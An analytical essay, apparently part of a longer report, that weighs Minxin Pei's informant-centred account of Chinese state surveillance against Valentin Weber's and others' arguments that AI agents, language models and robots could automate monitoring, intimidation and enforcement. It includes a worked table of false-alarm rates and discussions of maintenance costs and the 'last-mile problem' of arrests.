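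Individual arrests do not settle the question either. The civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong hid for nearly two months without using a mobile phone, though he sometimes went out to eat and exercise, before the authorities caught him in February 2020. Facial recognition, an informant or something else may have led them to him. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said that looking for proof in such cases is like looking for a needle in the sea.

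ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* adds that surveillance can be an effective means of control without working perfectly. Pei makes a similar point about informants, who he thinks deter people even when they report nothing. A camera that recognises nobody can also deter people if they believe it might recognise them. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, 57 per cent of respondents worried that facial recognition could track their whereabouts. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more worried than most people. Still, if Pei counts deterrence in favour of informants, he should also count it when he assesses cameras.

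### Social credit

Pei has become more sceptical of the social credit system, though less so than a comparison of his conclusions might suggest. In his 2020 article he found "significant progress" in working out what the system should do. The plans covered government workers, companies, social organisations and individuals. People with good records would get faster administrative approvals, while those who broke contracts or defaulted on loans could lose access to flights, better train seats, luxury hotels and bank services. The government also planned an internet blacklist that would include people who spread rumours.

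Pei was judging the design. He wrote in the same article that it would be a stretch to say China had reached its goals for 2020, and that the party seemed to have no answer to many of the technical and administrative problems. Most of the progress was in the commercial sector, where information is easier to collect. He also warned that even a small error rate could harm a frightening number of innocent people.

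In February 2024 Pei told Democracy Paradox that the social credit system had "not made much progress". He thought the biggest problem was integrating national and regional data, and that officials had no uniform way to code behaviour. If one city marks people down for any late payment and another only when a court has ruled against them, the same mark means different things in the two places, and a national database that combines them is of little use. Pei called information of this kind "essentially garbage" and expected the system to produce more noise than signal. Asia Society's *The Social Credit System* supports the view that the system is fairly crude, reporting that the government schemes use only official data, that a person is either on a list or not, and that officials make that decision by hand.

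The system could still become dangerous. In 2020 Pei found few open references to political control in the official documents, but he thought the term "untrustworthiness" was vague enough that the party could easily use a finished system against people it disliked. He again considered the system's "repressive potential" in an April 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, according to its summary. Officials can blacklist a critic without an accurate score, but poor data makes the system bad at finding critics they do not already know about. Pei told Cheung that if he had to bet, he would expect grid management to do better.

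### Who pays for the cameras

Local governments, which cover about 85 per cent of domestic security spending, also have to keep this equipment working, and Pei doubts they can afford it. Facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty, data networks are prone to glitches, and everything needs regular updates. Pei told Cheung that people imagine high technology saves money when "the opposite is true". He said a slowdown would hurt the technical side first, and probably more seriously than the human side.

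ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* confirms that local governments do most of the buying. It counted more than 14.3 billion renminbi of purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, which is certainly an underestimate. The burden on any one place is harder to judge. In 2018 the city of Zhoukou, in Henan, spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance, almost as much as its education budget, but this was only about 25 renminbi for each of its 11 million people. That education budget is too small to run the city's schools, so it probably leaves out what counties and other bodies spend. Fengtai, a Beijing district of 2 million people, spent about 64 renminbi per person on surveillance, but the total equalled only about 6 per cent of its police bureau's spending.

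These figures are for purchases, but Pei's argument is mostly about upkeep, for which he gives no figures. Even cheap Chinese cameras can be expensive to maintain by the million, but falling prices would make them easier to replace. Human watchers also cost money, since informants expect rewards and grid attendants need wages. His argument shows that a poorer China would probably have worse surveillance, but not that it would rely less on machines. Local officials were looking for savings even before the pandemic. The planners in Shawan, for example, suggested putting street lights and advertising screens on the camera posts.

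## Whether newer AI could replace the human watchers

Pei made nearly all his statements about surveillance technology between 2022 and 2024, and they mostly concern facial recognition, phone tracking and databases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read and summarise text. An AI agent built on such a model can act on what it reads, for instance by making or cancelling a booking. In principle, this software could do some of the work that Pei says officials and informants do.

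Pei does not appear to have said whether he thinks newer AI will replace the human watchers. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism*, an interview published on 4 March 2026, he mentions AI once, as an industry. He says optimists point to China's success with AI and electric vehicles, but he doubts these sectors can bring back broad growth. He also says the party used its new wealth after Tiananmen to develop surveillance, so that the social groups modernisation created would not dare to challenge it, but he does not discuss the equipment. Neither his November 2025 interview with China Leadership Monitor nor Anushree's summary of her March 2026 conversation with him mentions AI.

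In the Democracy Paradox interview, Pei still puts organisation first. He lists the marks of a totalitarian regime as a Leninist party that controls the state and all its armed forces, an official ideology, systematic terror, a leader with a personality cult, and control of the economy and of information. He calls Mussolini's Italy only "semi-totalitarian" because Mussolini lacked a party with that kind of reach into society. Nothing on the list requires advanced technology, but the list covers only what makes a regime totalitarian. It leaves open whether a party with good enough AI could manage with fewer people.

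### Weber's case for automation

Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, has answered Pei most directly. *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber 2025) divides the history of Chinese digital surveillance into stages. Until the early 2010s, police used cameras and databases mainly to find out where people were. From the middle of that decade, software also began to suggest what the police should do. Alibaba's City Brain, installed in Hangzhou in 2016, combines data from across the city. Weber says it can alert police to a protest, show them the nearest patrol cars and offer options for responding.

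He thinks language models will open a further stage, in which software acts for the police. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January 2025 model he describes as up to fifty times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. An AI agent could cancel the holiday of someone the state has told to stay in a certain area, or phone activists after a protest to warn them against joining the next one. It could also question suspects by phone and analyse their voices for signs of repentance. Officers would still have to confirm each action, though Weber expects most to approve them without much thought.

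Seven months later, Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, quoted Pei's claim that informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Weber accepts much of this, agreeing that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door and that the equipment is still mostly passive. However, he thinks the party is now adding drones, driverless cars and robots so that the system can act physically, which it could not do before. He also thinks the party wants surveillance that needs very little human participation.

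Weber describes both current practice and what he expects to happen, and much of his case depends on the predictions. He says drones already follow protesters and chatbots answer Hangzhou residents' administrative questions. In March 2025 police in the city's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, as part of a network of patrol machines with facial recognition. Lenovo has chosen two cities, Yichang and Wuyishan, for a system in which one AI agent directs others, while people set the goals and approve crucial decisions. But Weber quotes a police maxim in favour of "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and robots may only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not arrest anyone.

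The more frightening examples have not happened. Weber imagines a dissident's car locking its doors and driving her to a police station. He also describes a hypothetical scenario in which agents ban protesters from public transport, message their friends and put them through daily indoctrination by phone. He was less careful when he told Voice of America, for *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, that DeepSeek "can" cancel a dissident's hotel reservation. A model may well have that ability, but this does not mean Chinese police have connected one to hotel bookings.

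Other accounts of the market need the same caution. Wang, in *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, reported from a Beijing hotel where officers from all over the country listened to executives and government researchers explain how AI could perfect surveillance. Police interest is evidently strong, but a sales conference is poor evidence of what the products do. Prosecutors and courts are customers too, as part of what Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) call an "AI justice pipeline" in *The party's AI*.

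Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued more generally in 2026 that repression is limited because dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. He argued that AI removes this limit. An article in Lawfare makes the related claim that AI law enforcement can weaken the checks on executive power and concentrate that power among fewer people.

If Amodei is right, the party could do without some of the reluctant helpers Pei describes, such as the taxi driver who informs as little as possible. It would also face a new version of the danger that distributed surveillance is meant to prevent. Weber expects a national digital command centre soon, and the people running it would have the overview that the party has so far denied its security chiefs.

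### False alarms and missed threats

Weber does not think automation will make the party safe. In the autumn of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them to eat dumplings. The authorities watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones but were still surprised by how many students came, and in early November they abruptly shut the rides down. The students waved national flags and threatened nobody, but Weber sees the rides and the Covid protests of 2022 as evidence that people are still too unpredictable for any amount of surveillance to control. He also expects leaders to keep making bad decisions. If the economy falters, he writes, robots and cameras will not be able to contain the unrest.

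Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give a statistical reason for doubting prediction. Software that estimates how risky a person is needs a threshold above which it flags that person to the police. A low threshold catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people, which wastes police time and creates grievances. Raising it reduces these false alarms but misses more opponents. The problem is worst when real opponents are rare, because even a small error rate then applies to a very large number of innocent people. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. It finds most of the ten but wrongly flags about 10,000 others.

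The government's options look less bad if threats are more common. Suppose 14 million of China's 1.4 billion people are real threats, slightly more than the 10 to 13 million who are probably on the watch lists now. A loose system might catch 90 per cent of them and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, while a strict one might catch 60 per cent and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent. The table compares the results with those for a population in which only one person in 10,000 is a threat. All the rates are assumptions, since nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real ones.

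| Real threats | System | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Loose | 12.6 million | 13.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 14 million | Strict | 8.4 million | 1.4 million | 5.6 million |
| 140,000 | Loose | 126,000 | 14 million | 14,000 |
| 140,000 | Strict | 84,000 | 1.4 million | 56,000 |

If there are 14 million threats, slightly more than half the people the loose system flags are harmless. About six in seven of the people the strict system flags are real threats, and its list of 9.8 million names is a little shorter than the present watch lists. If there are 140,000 threats, the loose system flags 111 harmless people for every real threat, and even the strict system flags about 17.

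Whether this would overwhelm the police depends on what they do with each flag. If checking one person took five hours of police time, the loose system's 26.5 million flags would occupy about 66,000 officers for a year. That is most of the political police, on Pei's estimate of 60,000 to 100,000, but only about 3 per cent of the 2 million uniformed officers. Checking a new list of the same size every month would take nearly 800,000 officers. So the police could manage an occasional search of the whole population, but probably not a continuous one, unless software did most of the checking.

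Newer AI could replace the human watchers, and Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. Better software can reduce both kinds of error. The police could also run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the second test had the same error rates but used different evidence, such as private messages instead of movements, the loose system's 13.9 million false alarms would fall to about 139,000, and the system would still catch 11.3 million of the 14 million threats. In practice the tests would share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The trade-off between false alarms and missed threats would remain, but a government can accept it if both numbers are low enough.

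Their other objections concern the data, and these are harder to solve with better engineering. People change their slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats once they learn what the software looks for. Local officials hide incidents when the central government wants stability and inflate threats when it wants vigilance. Companies exaggerate their products' reliability. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested part of this argument with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. The study found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI censored new material. The drop in accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people say what they really think, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

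Yaqiu Wang, a human rights advocate who studies the Chinese government, told Lawfare something similar. She considers Chinese AI very powerful, but thinks surveillance may be less successful than it looks because China is not a free society. She and five other researchers also reject the assumption that the technology simply favours dictators (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*).

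None of this makes software worse than informants at finding unknown opponents. People are also guarded around informants, and very little of what informants report counts as enemy intelligence. Neither informants nor phone data prevented the 2022 protests. Many participants may have decided to protest only a few days beforehand, which would have left little to detect.

Officials are trying to find such people anyway. HRIC (2026), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes profiles that estimate people's "political risk" before they have taken any public action. The technology may also reduce protest, whether or not it predicts it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) cites research in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* which suggests that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI. An economist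 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the magazine that autocracies may come to look less violent as they get better at deterring unrest before it starts. This is preventive repression, which the economist thinks governments can carry out without costly police forces.

Part of the effect may come from fear of what the machines might do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. They expect the fear to fade as people see the system fail. One of their examples is the 2022 rural bank crisis in Henan, when officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The episode discredited the codes, but it was a deliberate act by officials rather than a software error.

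### Reading reports and recruiting informants

AI's clearest advantage is in reading. The East German secret police collected more information than their analysts could process, and Weber says electronic records and AI have made processing it trivially easy. By Pei's figures, China's *xinxiyuan* produce roughly 4 to 6 million reports, most of which are not passed on. Language models can read them all, group the complaints about a particular factory or bank, and send officials a summary.

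This would make informants more useful without replacing any of them, since somebody still has to write the reports. It would be a bigger change if the police used the same models on private messages and recorded calls. Monitoring everyone, rather than only the most important targets, would once have taken an impossible number of people, but software removes that obstacle. The police would then have much of the private conversation that, in Pei's account, they need informants to report. They would still miss what people say only face to face.

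That gap could matter for enforcing a new law on ethnic unity, which came into force in the summer of 2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. That is plausible for online posts and perhaps for recordings of lessons. What parents tell their children at home is much harder to monitor without a microphone in the room, and a teacher or neighbour may be the one who finds out.

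Combining data has also become easier since ChinaFile's 2020 study. Weber reports that Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei now share data across provincial borders, as do Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The two regions together have about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. He thinks the party's leaders will get a more honest picture from cameras than from officials who want promotion. That is probably true of a street riot but less true of a risk score, because local officials can still influence what goes into the score and which alerts they pass on. Weber says information from Tibet still travels through layers of bureaucrats.

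Newer AI affects recruitment less directly than any other part of Pei's argument. Software cannot offer a student party membership or threaten a driver's licence renewal, though it could help officials choose whom to approach. It could also reduce the number of informants they need, especially those who report on prices, lay-offs and the public mood. The small group of police agents who infiltrate churches and dissident circles would be harder to replace, because their targets have to trust them.

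### Visits and arrests

Pei said in 2024 that a robot could not visit the people on the lists, and in October 2025 Weber agreed that robots did not yet do so. But the police could automate much of a visit without a robot. An officer who visits before a sensitive date checks whether the person is at home, tells them to stay there, and threatens them by standing at the door. The police can usually tell from a phone's location whether the person is at home. An automated call could give the instruction to stay, and blocking train tickets could help enforce it. Weber suggests that an agent might block all transport purchases through a person's WeChat Pay account while still allowing payments for food and bills.

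If this worked for most people, the police could save their visits for those who had switched off their phones or ignored the call. Pei's limit on how many people the police can watch would be much less strict. The threat would be weaker, since Pei and Weber both think a person at the door is the most intimidating, but someone who has just found that she can't travel by train may understand it without a visit.

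Even if AI does the watching, people still have to make the arrests. Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page summarises an October 2026 article in which Lian calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem". He argues that AI lets rulers see far more, but they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. In November 2022, officers had to go and find the protesters who had been identified through their phones. Amodei's argument applies fully only when machines can make arrests too. Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents, but until they do, the party needs police who will obey orders in a crisis, when the orders are likely to be most unpopular.

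### What automation would cost

Pei's view that high technology does not save money needs revising for software. Weber considers DeepSeek's reasoning model cheap enough for AI agents to spread widely. If, for illustration, a model could read an informant's short report for a tenth of a cent, six million reports would cost $6,000. At a full cent each, they would cost $60,000. The informants' rewards would almost certainly cost far more.

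Hardware costs much more to maintain. Weber counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, which need to be cleaned, connected and eventually replaced, and patrol robots need charging and repair. Specialised identification systems can also be expensive. Tatlow and Feng report that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying fingerprint and palm print systems to the Hong Kong police. Officers' wages also do not fall as computing gets cheaper.

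Cheap software therefore changes which part of the system a poor local government would cut. Pei expected an economic slowdown to hurt surveillance technology before it hurt the human watchers. That may still be true of cameras. But a county that can no longer afford to replace its cameras could keep the software that processes its reports and phone records, and might find it easier to do without some of the people who used to read them.
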